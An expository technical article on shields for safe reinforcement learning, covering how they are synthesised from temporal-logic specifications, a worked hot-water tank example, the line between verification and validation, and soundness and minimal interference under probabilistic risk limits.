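# Verification and validation of shields for reinforcement learning

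## What a shield is and how one is computed

A shield is a runtime component that restricts or replaces the actions of a reinforcement learning agent so that a safety specification holds. Engineers compute it in advance from the specification, which formally states what must never happen, and an environment model, which formally describes how the environment can respond to each action. During and after training, the shield permits only actions after which the agent can still avoid every forbidden situation, provided the environment behaves as the model describes. The computation doesn't use the agent's internals, so the agent can be a neural network too large to analyse.

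The idea of a shield comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields to protect circuits too complex to verify as a whole. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller's full logic may involve sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but only three rules matter for safety: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A small circuit attached to the controller's output can enforce these rules and leave everything else unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning agents and added a model of the environment, because whether an agent's action does harm usually depends on what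 the environment does next.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error. At each time step $t$, it observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward $r_t$. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Learning algorithms adjust the policy to maximise the expected return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

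The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set $S$ of states with one initial state, a set $A$ of actions, a transition function $P$ and a reward function $R$. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, $P(s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent does not know $P$ at the start and has to learn about it by acting.

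An agent penalized heavily for collisions learns to avoid them only after it has had some. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out that even a trained agent acting on its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. They sort the remedies into three families: reshaping the reward, adding a second cost function as a constraint, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime, as shields do.

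### From a safety rule to an automaton

Engineers often write the specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to Boolean logic. A formula describes traces, which are sequences of observations and actions with one entry per time step. $X p$ holds if $p$ is true at the next step, $G p$ if $p$ is true at every step from now on, and $F p$ if $p$ is true now or at some later step. $p\,U\,q$ holds if $q$ is true now or at some later step and $p$ is true at every step before that. So $G(r \lor X g)$ requires that at every step either $r$ is true now or $g$ is true one step later.

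The formulas relevant to shields here are safety specifications. If a trace violates a safety specification, it has a finite prefix whose every continuation also violates it. For example, "the tank never falls below one litre" and "once opened, the valve stays open for at least three seconds" are safety specifications. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not, because a drone that has not yet arrived may still do so.

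A known algorithm translates any LTL safety formula into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads a trace one step at a time and changes state at each step. Some of its states are safe, and a trace satisfies the specification exactly when the machine never leaves them. The automaton serves as the shield's memory. In the traffic-light example it needs three safe states: highway green, farm road green, and both red. Because the rule forbids green from changing directly from one road to the other, there is no transition between the two green states. Any step that has no transition to a safe state leads to an error state.

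### The abstraction

The specification defines what counts as a violation, but a shield that waits until a violation is one step away may be too late to prevent it. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but lethal at high speed. A shield for that car has to brake long before a violation would occur, and computing how early requires a description of how the car moves.

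The environment description can be an abstraction, a simplified model meant to allow every behaviour that the real environment can show. It may also allow behaviours that the real environment cannot show. Alshiekh and colleagues define an abstraction as a second automaton, which reads pairs of actions and observations. No trace of the real MDP may drive this automaton out of its safe states. The automaton records what can happen next but not how probable it is, and it can be finite even when the real environment has infinitely many states. A function called an observer maps real states to the labels that the automaton reads.

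The model used for a shield is meant largely to leave out details that don't affect safety. In the drone example of Könighofer and colleagues, the temperature and the delivery address don't affect collisions, so the model can omit both, even though the agent may need the address to complete its task.

### The safety game and its winning region

Running the specification automaton and the abstraction side by side defines a two-player game. Each game state pairs a state from one with a state from the other. In the version that Cano and colleagues use, the agent picks an action $a$ in state $s$, and the environment then picks the next state from the set $T(s,a)$ of possible successors. The agent wins if play never reaches an unsafe state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every possible case without assuming that anyone is hostile. It also makes the method cautious, because a rare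 gust of wind counts as much as a common one.

If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the agent wins immediately. Alshiekh and colleagues include this rule because the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction. Without it, the shield would have to guard against behaviour that the abstraction excludes, and it might find no safe action at all. The rule also means that the shield's guarantee depends on how accurately the abstraction describes the real environment.

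Solving the game means finding the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. This set is the winning region $W$. The algorithm works backwards from failure. Let $D_0$ be the set of unsafe states, and at each round add the states in which every action could go wrong:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a,\ T(s,a) \text{ contains a state of } D_k \,\}$$

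The number of states is finite, so the set eventually stops growing. The final set is the fixpoint, and $W$ contains every state outside it. The computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the first rounds with a drone flying over a map of square cells in a south-west wind. From cell 4A the drone can go north or east, but in either case the wind can push it diagonally into a building in cell 5B. No action is certain to avoid the crash, so the first round removes 4A. The next two rounds remove cells from which the wind can force a crash within two and then three steps, although nothing in those cells looks dangerous yet.

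Once $W$ is known, the shield allows, in each state $s$ of $W$, the set of actions $\{a : T(s,a) \subseteq W\}$, which keep the game inside $W$ no matter what the environment picks. This set is never empty, because the backward computation would have removed any state without such an action. No other action can be safely added, because it might lead to a state from which the environment can force a violation. Cano and colleagues call the resulting strategy maximally permissive, meaning that it permits every play that any other winning strategy permits.

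### A worked example: the hot-water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues work the construction through on a tank of hot water with a capacity of 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save heating energy. How energy use depends on the filling level is unknown, and the agent has to learn it. The shield never needs to know. What the designers do know is that between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, that between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and that none flows in while it is closed. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In LTL, with one step per second:

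$$G(\text{level} > 0) \land G(\text{level} < 100)$$
$$\land\; G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \to (XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$
$$\land\; G\big((\text{close} \land X\,\text{open}) \to (XX\,\text{open} \land XXX\,\text{open})\big)$$

The specification automaton has six safe states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one second, two seconds, or at least three. The abstraction has a hundred states, one for each one-litre band. Band 3, for example, covers levels from 3 litres up to but not including 4. Band 0 counts as dry, and anything above band 99 counts as an overflow. The hundred bands and six valve states give 600 combinations. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all failures into one error state and all departures from the abstraction into one "paradise" state, where the agent always wins, which brings the game to 602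 states.

The shield keeps track of the level by reading it every second. It does not estimate the level from the flows. In the published diagrams each arrow carries an action together with the band observed after it. With the valve closed, the level can stay in its band or fall by one. With the valve open the net flow lies between 0 and 2 litres, so the level can stay, rise by one or rise by two. A reading of band 1 straight after band 3 fits no arrow. The game then moves to the paradise state, where every action is allowed. (The formal definition in the same paper has the environment move first in each round. The diagrams only make sense if the action comes first, since the level could hardly respond to a setting that nobody has chosen yet.)

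Suppose the valve has been open for a while and the agent chooses to close it. The valve must then stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can leave and nothing comes in. The level must still be at least 1 afterwards, so the valve may close only at level 4 or above ($4 - 3 = 1$). At level 3, the tank could go from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, and the published excerpt of the game shows this path to the error state. The shield has to block closing at level 3 because the abstraction permits this path, even though it might not occur, for example if nobody draws water during those three seconds.

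The same reasoning applies to opening the valve near the tank's upper limit. If no water leaves, three seconds with the valve open can add as much as 6 litres. From level 93 the tank reaches at most $93 + 6 = 99$, which is allowed. From 94 it could reach 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve at any level above 93.

The backward computation finds both thresholds automatically. Its first round removes six combinations. It removes level 1 when the valve must stay closed for one or two more seconds, because the next second can empty the tank, and levels 98 and 99 when the valve must stay open for one or two more seconds, because the next second can overfill it. The second round removes level 2 when the valve must stay closed for two more seconds, and levels 96 and 97 when it must stay open for two more seconds. A third round removes nothing. Alshiekh and colleagues state only the thresholds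 4 and 93. The other entries below follow from their automata by the same arithmetic.

| Valve setting so far | Levels in the winning region | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for three seconds or more | 1 to 99 | stay closed at 2 or above; open at 93 or below |
| Open for one second | 1 to 95 | stay open |
| Open for two seconds | 1 to 97 | stay open |
| Open for three seconds or more | 1 to 99 | stay open at 97 or below; close at 4 or above |
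| Closed for one second | 3 to 99 | stay closed |
| Closed for two seconds | 2 to 99 | stay closed |

So if the level sinks to 1 with the valve closed, the shield opens the valve and does not let it close again until the level has reached 4. Near the bottom of the tank, the bands make the shield slightly stricter than necessary. A tank with 3.5 litres would still hold half a litre after the worst three seconds, but the abstraction puts 3.5 litres in the same band as 3, so the shield blocks the closing. Near the top, the bands add no unnecessary restriction. A tank with 93.9 litres can reach 99.9 at most, and the shield allows the valve to open.

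For their experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues built a concrete MDP of the tank in which energy use has several local minima. Computing the shield took less than a second. Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but markedly sooner with it.

### Pre-shields and post-shields

The same winning region yields two kinds of shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shields. Suppose the valve has been closed for a minute and the tank stands at 95 litres. A pre-shield offers only "close". A post-shield lets the agent choose first, then keeps the valve closed even if the agent chose "open".

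A pre-shield leaves the final choice with the agent, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Könighofer and colleagues note that such versions exist for several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning. A post-shield works with any agent, even one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. However, it can disrupt learning. If the agent selects one action and the shield executes another, the resulting reward belongs to the executed action, but a naive set-up credits it to the action the agent selected. The designer also has to decide how the shield chooses a replacement. It can be a fixed action such as braking, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

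When the shield overrules an action, the designers can either punish the agent for proposing it or give that action the reward earned by its replacement. Under the second scheme, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Punishment gives the agent a reason to stop, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy never proposes unsafe actions. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training under either scheme.

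Current tools automate most of this. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes the shield once before training and then wraps it around the environment as a pre-shield or a post-shield. The library also computes probabilistic shields, which allow a stated risk. The user must still supply the environment model, the safety property, the risk threshold and the observer, which is a short function that turns each raw observation into a state of the model.

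## Verifying a shield and validating it

TempestPy can compute a correct shield from these inputs and the machine can still be unsafe, because the computation doesn't check the inputs against the machine. The shield therefore needs both verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the shield satisfies its specification in every environment that conforms to the model. Validation means checking whether the specification, the model and the observer fit the real task.

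### Where the two words come from

The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the best-known version of the distinction in 1984, as two questions. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes them as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Engineers verify the hot-water tank's shield by checking that it keeps the modelled tank within its limits, and validate it by checking that the real tank then behaves as its owners want.

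IEEE Standard 1012 gives longer definitions. In an earlier edition (IEEE, 2005), verification provides objective evidence of whether a product conforms to its requirements at each stage of development. Validation provides evidence of whether the product satisfies the system requirements allocated to it, solves the right problem, and suits its intended use and its users' needs. The standard's examples of solving the right problem include modelling physical laws correctly and using the proper assumptions about the system, and a shield depends on both. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) still separates conformity to requirements from fitness for the intended use.

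NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the agency's procedure for independent checks of mission software, adopts the IEEE definitions of verification and validation and adds a shorter definition of each. The shorter definition of validation is determining whether a system satisfies its specified requirements, which is hard to tell apart from verification.

### Five premises

Anyone who claims that a shielded agent is safe in the real world relies on five premises:

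1. The shield meets the specification in every environment that conforms to the model.
2. The real environment conforms to the model.
3. The observer reports the state that the environment is really in.
4. The running code is the shield that the engineers proved correct, and it acts in time.
5. The specification captures what people intended.

If the real tank conforms to the model, the model allows everything that happens in any run of the tank. If the observer is right, the level stored in the shield's memory matches the level in the tank. If the code is the proved shield and acts in time, the valve receives only settings that the proved shield permits. When all three conditions hold, premise 1 implies that the run satisfies the specification. Premise 5 is needed to conclude that nothing happened that people wanted to prevent.

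This argument fails if any one of its five premises is false, however much care goes into the other four. The tank might still run for years without overflowing, but the proof would no longer be a reason to expect that.

### Breaking the water tank

In the tank, the shield lets the valve close at 4 litres or more and open at 93 litres or less, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Each of the following cases violates only one premise.

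Suppose first that the program that solves the safety game has a bug and stops after one backward round, although it needs two. The shield then lets the valve close at 3 litres. The model allows an outflow of 1 litre per second, so the level can fall to 2, then 1, then 0. The shield is stuck as soon as the level reaches 2, because keeping the valve closed can empty the tank and opening it breaks the three-second rule. The tank behaved as modelled, so the fault lies entirely in the shield (premise 1).

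Now suppose the shield is correct, but somebody has connected a second shower, which raises the real outflow to 1.5 litres per second when the model allows at most 1. At 4 litres the agent closes the valve and the shield permits it. Three seconds at the real outflow rate would remove 4.5 litres, so the tank is empty after about 2.7 seconds (premise 2). Correcting the model would not lead to a better shield. The inflow may be as low as 1 litre per second, so an outflow of 1.5 can drain the tank from any level even with the valve open, and the winning region is empty. Könighofer and colleagues note that nobody can compute a shield when no safe action exists, and that the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirements if possible. For this tank, a larger inlet pipe would probably be better.

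A gauge that reads 2 litres low breaks premise 3. Suppose the tank contains 95 litres. The gauge shows 93, so the shield lets the valve open. With an inflow of 2 litres per second and no outflow, the true level reaches 101 litres after three seconds, one litre over the tank's capacity.

Premise 4 fails if each command reaches the valve one second late. Suppose the valve has been closed for a while and the level is 2, where the shield still allows it to stay closed. A second later the level is 1 and the shield orders the valve to open, but the valve stays shut for one more second and the last litre runs out. The proof relies on the inflow starting in the same second as the command. A typing error in the installed table of thresholds would also break this premise.

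Finally, suppose that the heater needs at least 10 litres of water around it, but the specification only requires a level between 0 and 100. The shield may let the level sink to 1 before it opens the valve, and if inflow and outflow then both run at 1 litre per second, the level stays at 1. The heater burns out (premise 5), even though the shield has been proved correct, the flows are within their limits, the gauge is exact and the code does what the proof assumed.

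Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. With an outflow of 1.5, the level drops from 4 to 2.5 in the first second, which the shield reads as a fall from band 4 to band 2. The model excludes such a fall, so the mismatch is recorded before the tank runs dry. The late valve also produces a reading that the model excludes, a falling level after an order to open, but by then the tank is dry. The faulty gauge shows 93, 95 and 97 as the tank fills, and these readings all fit the model, as do those from the tank with the unprotected heater. Comparing readings with the model therefore can't expose either fault. Someone has to check the gauge against a second instrument to find the first, and ask what the heater needs to find the second.

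### Which premises are verification

Premises 1 and 4 belong to verification because engineers check each by comparing an artefact with the written description it should satisfy. For premise 1, they compare the shield with the specification and the model, usually by exhaustive computation or mathematical proof. For premise 4, they compare the running code with the shield's design. They may well check timing by measuring it on the actual hardware, but this is still verification because they are checking whether a product meets a stated requirement, such as a response within one second.

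Premises 3 and 5 belong to validation. Whether the gauge is right depends on the water in the tank, and whether the specification is right depends on what the owners want, so a program cannot check either premise just by reading a document. Könighofer and colleagues make this point about observers with a vision system, noting that a shield can ensure that the system never reaches a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the vision system classifies an object correctly.

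Premise 2 can belong to verification or validation, depending on what an author means by the environment. IEEE's definition places it under validation, because it lists physical laws and system assumptions there. In papers on shields, however, the environment is often itself a mathematical object. Alshiekh and colleagues define conformance as a relation between an automaton and an MDP. Someone who has that MDP written out, for instance because the "real" environment is a computer game with known rules, can try to prove the relation. Such a proof compares two formal objects, so it would be odd not to call it verification. Nobody has the MDP for a physical tank, so the premise there rests on flow measurements and the data sheets of pumps and valves, and checking it is validation.

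The standards add to the confusion. IEEE's 2004 edition requires engineers to examine whether the limits of their modelling are realistic, but it assigns this task to verification and validation jointly. In the shorter definition that NASA prints, verification means checking whether the products of a development phase satisfy the conditions set at its start. If a project required a model that allows every outflow measured in the past year, checking the model against those records would count as verification, even though next year's outflow might be higher. So when engineers report that they have verified an environment model, readers need to know which description of the environment they checked it against.

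### What the shield does when the model is wrong

A shield's proof remains valid when the environment departs from the model, but only because the proof promises nothing about that case. The reason is the rule that the agent wins once the environment leaves the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues write it into the safe states of the game. Let $Q$ be the states of the specification automaton and $F$ the safe ones among them. Let $Q_M$ be the states of the abstraction and $F_M$ its safe ones, where leaving $F_M$ means that the environment has done something the abstraction excludes. The safe states of the game are

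$$F^g = (F \times Q_M) \cup (Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)).$$

A game state therefore counts as safe if the specification is intact or if the abstraction has failed. This includes states in which the specification has been violated and the abstraction has failed. Suppose the tank holds 2 litres and the valve has been closed for a while. The shield lets the valve stay closed because, under the model, the tank can lose at most 1 litre in the next second. If it loses 2 litres instead, the tank is dry, but the agent still wins under this definition because the abstraction has failed.

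The correctness proof in the same paper likewise shows that the specification can fail only if the abstraction has failed. This is the implication "if the environment conforms, the specification holds", which is true whenever the environment does not conform. So premise 1 stays true for the tank with an outflow of 1.5 litres per second, even while that tank runs dry.

Under this definition, the game enters the paradise state for good when the reading drops from band 4 to band 2, and the shield stays permissive even if the outflow returns to normal a second later. The tank still holds 2.5 litres at that moment. Opening the valve at once would break the three-second rule and cause some wear, but it would at least gain time. The shield does not favour this over keeping the valve closed.

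Könighofer and colleagues say that designers need to define a fallback, such as braking, landing, or allowing only the safest possible action, for when the system enters a state outside the winning region. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the paradise state lies inside the winning region because the agent always wins from there. A fallback that starts only when the system leaves the winning region would not start when the system enters the paradise state, so engineers have to attach the alarm or the fallback to the paradise state itself.

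### Compatible environments

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, specify the conditions the environment must satisfy for shields that control continuous motion. In one example, a train with position $x$ and speed $v$ must stop before a point $e$ on the track. The agent commands an acceleration $u$, but the real acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. The shield estimates bounds on these constants from noisy measurements while the train runs, and it permits more actions as the bounds tighten. The environment therefore has to match the model in both the train's motion and the measurement noise.

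The package of model, safety condition and estimation rules has four parts that matter here. The controller lists the permitted actions. The plant uses differential equations to describe the motion between two control decisions. The invariant is a condition that every permitted step preserves; for the train, it requires enough room to brake to a stop before $e$. The noise declaration gives the probability distribution of the measurement errors.

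A compatible environment is an MDP with a translation into the terms of this package. The translation includes a mapping $m$ from the MDP's states to the model's, a mapping from the MDP's actions onto the controller's and a mapping back, the values $c$ of the known constants, and the true values $w$ of the unknown ones. It also includes a function that gives the measurements available in each state, and a function $\mu$ that gives the probability of each measured value. Two conditions must hold.

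The first concerns motion. Take any states $s$ and $s'$, any action $a$ and any values of the bounds. Suppose that $s'$ can follow $s$ after action $a$, that the model's assumptions, the bounds and the invariant all hold in $m(s)$, and that the controller permits $a$ there. Let $z$ be the model state just after the controller has carried out $a$. Then the plant must be able to lead from $z$ to the state that really follows:

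$$(z,\, m(s')) \in [\![\mathrm{Plant}]\!](c, w)$$

The second condition concerns measurement. For every state $s$ and every possible result $o$, the real probability of measuring $o$ must equal the one that follows from the declared noise $\eta$:

$$\Pr_{\eta}\big[\mathrm{Obs}(m(s), \eta) = o\big] = \mu(s)(o)$$

The condition on motion is weaker than the corresponding definition by Alshiekh and colleagues, whose abstraction must cover every run of the MDP, whatever the agent does. Feng and colleagues only require the model to be right for permitted actions in states that satisfy the invariant. Their train model may be wrong about a train that accelerates ten metres before $e$, because the shield never lets that happen. Anyone testing the model against a real train can therefore skip many dangerous experiments.

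The plant also limits the time between two control decisions to $T$ seconds, so the environment is incompatible if the controller takes longer. The "acts in time" half of premise 4 therefore becomes part of premise 2 in this framework, but someone still has to measure the delay.

Feng and colleagues prove that, in a compatible environment, a system that starts in a state where the assumptions, bounds and invariant hold stays safe forever with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The designers choose $\varepsilon$ in advance, and the paper mentions $10^{-6}$ as a typical value. $\varepsilon$ covers only the risk that measurement noise leads to a wrong bound, not the chance that the brakes are worn or that the track has a slope the equations leave out. Feng and colleagues state that no safety guarantee is possible without compatibility.

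Compatibility doesn't guarantee a correct observer either, because the definition accepts any state mapping $m$ that satisfies the two conditions. Suppose the train's positioning system places the train 2 metres behind its true position. The equations of motion are the same everywhere on the track, so the shifted positions still obey them and the environment is still compatible. The theorem then guarantees that the *reported* position never passes $e$, but the train itself may stop 2 metres past it. The same problem arises with the tank's gauge, because Alshiekh and colleagues define conformance through the labels that the observer assigns, and readings that are always 2 litres low still rise and fall as the model allows. Premise 3 therefore needs its own evidence, even after conformance is established.

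### Whether validation reduces to verification

One might object that validation is only verification that no one has done yet. Once the tank's owners write down that the heater needs 10 litres, a program can check whether the specification guarantees it. If they wrote down all their other intentions too, nothing would remain to validate.

Some definitions support this view. Course slides from UC Irvine, following Boehm's 1984 paper, define validation as evaluating finished software to ensure that it complies with its requirements. *System Validation*, an article in the online systems engineering guide SEBoK, describes validation as showing that a system satisfies its system requirements and eventually its stakeholders' requirements. If validation means only this, it differs from verification only in which document the engineers check against.

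The objection is right that writing intentions down moves work from validation to verification, but engineers should welcome that because they no longer have to remember to account for the heater. With "at least 10 litres" in the specification, the same backward computation raises the lowest level at which the valve may close from 4 litres to 13, since 3 litres can be lost in three seconds.

But the new sentence is also a requirement, and it can be wrong. Perhaps the heater needs 10 litres only at full power, or the figure comes from the manual of another model. Checking the specification against the sentence cannot settle this, and a further document explaining the sentence could be wrong too. Somebody eventually has to ask the people concerned or look at the heater. This is presumably why NASA's software engineering handbook calls for validating the requirements themselves, partly to understand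 the intent behind them and to gain confidence that they are realistic for the intended use. SEBoK's article likewise says the overall purpose of validation is to gain confidence that the system can achieve its intended mission under specific operating conditions, which requires more than agreement between documents.

The objection is even weaker for the model and the observer, where the missing information is about the world rather than anyone's intention. Engineers can assume that the outflow never exceeds 1 litre per second and prove many things from that assumption, but whether it is true depends on the pipes and on how much water people are using.

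## The properties a correct shield must have

The first of the five premises, that the shield meets the specification in every environment that conforms to the model, sounds like one claim. For a shield that promises absolute safety, it breaks down into three properties that engineers can check:

- **Soundness.** Whatever the agent proposes and however the modelled environment responds, the actions the shield permits never lead to a violation.
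- **Absence of deadlock.** In every state the shielded agent can reach, the shield permits at least one action.
- **Minimal interference.** The shield blocks an action only if the environment could force a violation after it.

Könighofer and colleagues list soundness and minimal interference as the requirements for a shield. Deadlock often goes unmentioned because the standard construction rules it out, but anyone who examines a finished shield should check for it. The faulty shield in the water-tank example gets stuck at level 2, but every action it permits leads to a state that is still safe, so checking only the permitted actions would not reveal the error.

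A shield built from the winning region has all three properties because the region contains no unsafe state and no dead end, and the shield blocks only actions that could lead out of the region.

These properties don't conflict because any violation of absolute safety happens within a single run, which the shield observes. Whether the agent's next action is safe doesn't depend on what the agent would have done if the environment had moved differently.

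### Why soundness alone is weak evidence

A shield that only lets a drone stay parked is sound, provided a parked drone can't violate the specification. It also never deadlocks.

The water tank has no equivalent of parking, but a shield for it can be just as useless. Whenever the three-second rule leaves a choice, such a shield permits only "open" below level 50 and only "close" at level 50 or above. The correct shield allows closing from level 4 and opening up to level 93, so this one always keeps the tank in the winning region. It is sound and free of deadlock, but it acts as a float switch, and the agent that was supposed to learn to save energy has no influence on the valve.

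So a proof of soundness needs a second result about how much the shield allows. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) states both properties in a form that also covers probabilities. It defines a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's current choice, and returns the choice to execute. A choice can be a single action or a probability distribution over actions. Applying the function at every step turns the agent's policy $\pi$ into a shielded policy $\pi'$. Soundness means that $\pi'$ is safe for every $\pi$, and minimal interference means that $\pi' = \pi$ whenever $\pi$ is already safe. Deadlock can't occur under this definition, because the function always returns a choice.

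### A risk limit checked at every step

Often no policy is absolutely safe. Könighofer and colleagues mention a drone that can't be guaranteed to avoid other aircraft if they behave highly irregularly. Designers may then accept a small risk and specify a limit on the probability of a violation. They usually measure this risk over a finite number of steps, such as the length of a mission, because an event with a small probability at every step will almost surely happen if the system runs forever.

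The obvious way to adapt the shield is to compute, for each action, the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it, and to permit the action if that probability is within the limit. Könighofer and colleagues use a four-step example to show how this can fail. In each of the states $S_0$ to $S_3$, the agent chooses between two actions. Action $A$ always leads to the next state, while action $B$ leads there with probability 0.9 and to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification limits the probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps to 0.1, so a policy that takes $B$ at most once satisfies it.

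Suppose the agent takes $B$ every time. The shield's calculation and the actual risk then develop as follows (the totals are simple arithmetic):

| State | Lowest achievable risk after taking $B$ | Total risk, counted from the start |
|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $S_1$ | 0.1 | $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ |
| $S_2$ | 0.1 | $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$ |
| $S_3$ | 0.1 | $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$ |

Every check passes and is correct. After each $B$, the agent could keep the remaining risk at zero by choosing $A$ from then on, but nothing forces it to. The shield calculates risk from the current state, which the agent has reached unharmed, so the total leaves out the risks the agent has already taken.

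The alternatives that Könighofer and colleagues consider also have drawbacks. The shield could block $B$ after the agent has taken it. Permissive policies work this way, but they tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict an agent because of risks that did not materialise. The shield could also block $B$ altogether. That works in this example, but in general such a shield can block every action even though safe policies exist. Lowering the limit for each step doesn't help much either, because keeping the total risk at 0.1 over four steps would allow each step a risk of at most $1 - 0.9^{1/4} \approx 0.026$, which again rules out $B$ completely.

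Shields with a limit at every step can still be useful. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone on a grid where wind blew it off course with a probability of 5 percent, using shields that looked 20 steps ahead with limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer crashes during training. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with a limit of 0. But because the limit applies at each step, a limit of 0.05 doesn't guarantee that at most 5 percent of missions end in a crash.

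### Comparing an action with the safest alternative

A fixed limit has another problem. In some states every available action is risky, and a shield with a fixed limit would block them all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Let $\mathrm{val}(s,a)$ be the lowest achievable probability of a violation after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a chosen number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, their $\delta$-shield permits $a$ if

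$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{val}(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a'} \mathrm{val}(s,a').$$

With $\delta = 1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it allows every action. With $\delta = 0.5$ it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. Since the $\delta$-shield always allows the safest action, it never causes a deadlock.

However, the test doesn't use the risk limit in the specification. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and another action has a risk of 0.2. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield permits the riskier action, and a single decision takes the agent to twice the limit. The shield can also be too strict. If the safest action has no risk, the right-hand side is zero, and the shield blocks every action with any risk. In the four-step example, it would never permit $B$, although taking $B$ once is fine. Heck and colleagues prove that both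 failures can occur for every $\delta$ and every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1.

Excess risk also accumulates. If $A$ instead had a risk of 0.05 at each step of the four-step example, the shield with $\delta = 0.5$ would then permit $B$ every time. An agent that always took $B$ would have the same total risk of 0.34, while always taking $A$ would keep the total below 0.19.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the specification with high probability. They also describe a stricter test, which compares a fixed limit with the risk if the agent makes the worst possible decisions from then on. This would guarantee that the risk stays within the limit, but it might leave the agent with no permitted action.

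Jansen and colleagues' evidence for the $\delta$-shield is empirical. In the arcade game Pac-Man, where ghosts hunt the player through a maze, a shield that looked ten steps ahead raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 percent in a small maze with one ghost. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, though its average score rose from −129 to 340. They explain that ten steps are too few to keep several ghosts from encircling the player. A $\delta$-shield can thus make a learning agent much safer, but engineers can't use $\delta$ to certify its total risk.

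### No shield can be both sound and minimally interfering under a risk limit

Heck and colleagues prove that no test can keep the total risk within the limit and leave every safe policy alone in every MDP. For every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a small MDP in which no shield is both sound and minimally interfering.

The counterexample for a limit of 0.5 begins with a fair coin toss that sends the agent to state $s_1$ or $s_2$. In each state, the agent can choose "stop", which is harmless, or "go", which leads to the bad state for certain.

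An agent that goes in only one of the two states has a total risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, but going in both raises the total to 1.

Suppose the coin toss leads to $s_1$ and the agent chooses "go". If the shield blocks this, it interferes with an agent that would have stopped in $s_2$ and was therefore safe. So a minimally interfering shield has to allow "go" in $s_1$. By the same argument, it has to allow "go" in $s_2$. But then it also allows the agent that goes in both states, so it isn't sound.

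The shield fails because each run visits only one of the two states. When the agent chooses "go" in $s_1$, the history is the same whether it would have stopped or gone in $s_2$, but the agent is safe in only one of these cases. Heck and colleagues explain that probabilistic safety concerns the whole tree of possible runs, while a shield observes a single path through it. This problem does not arise with a limit of 0, because "go" in $s_1$ is then forbidden whatever the agent does in $s_2$. They extend the result to other limits by adding a suitable random step before the same example.

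### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since a shield can't have both properties in full, Heck and colleagues define shields that keep one and weaken the other. Their optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken compared with the safest possible behaviour. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest achievable risk from state $s$, let $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ be the lowest achievable risk after making choice $d$ there, and let $\Pr(h_k)$ be the probability of the history up to step $k$. With a risk limit $\nu$ and initial state $s_0$, the shield permits the agent's choice as long as

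$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big) \;\le\; \nu - V_{\min}(s_0).$$

In the original four-step example, where $A$ has no risk, the right-hand side is 0.1. The first $B$ brings the total to 0.1, and the shield permits it. A second $B$ would add $0.9 \times 0.1$ and bring the total to 0.19, so the shield blocks it. The running total therefore fixes the failure in that example for an agent that doesn't randomise.

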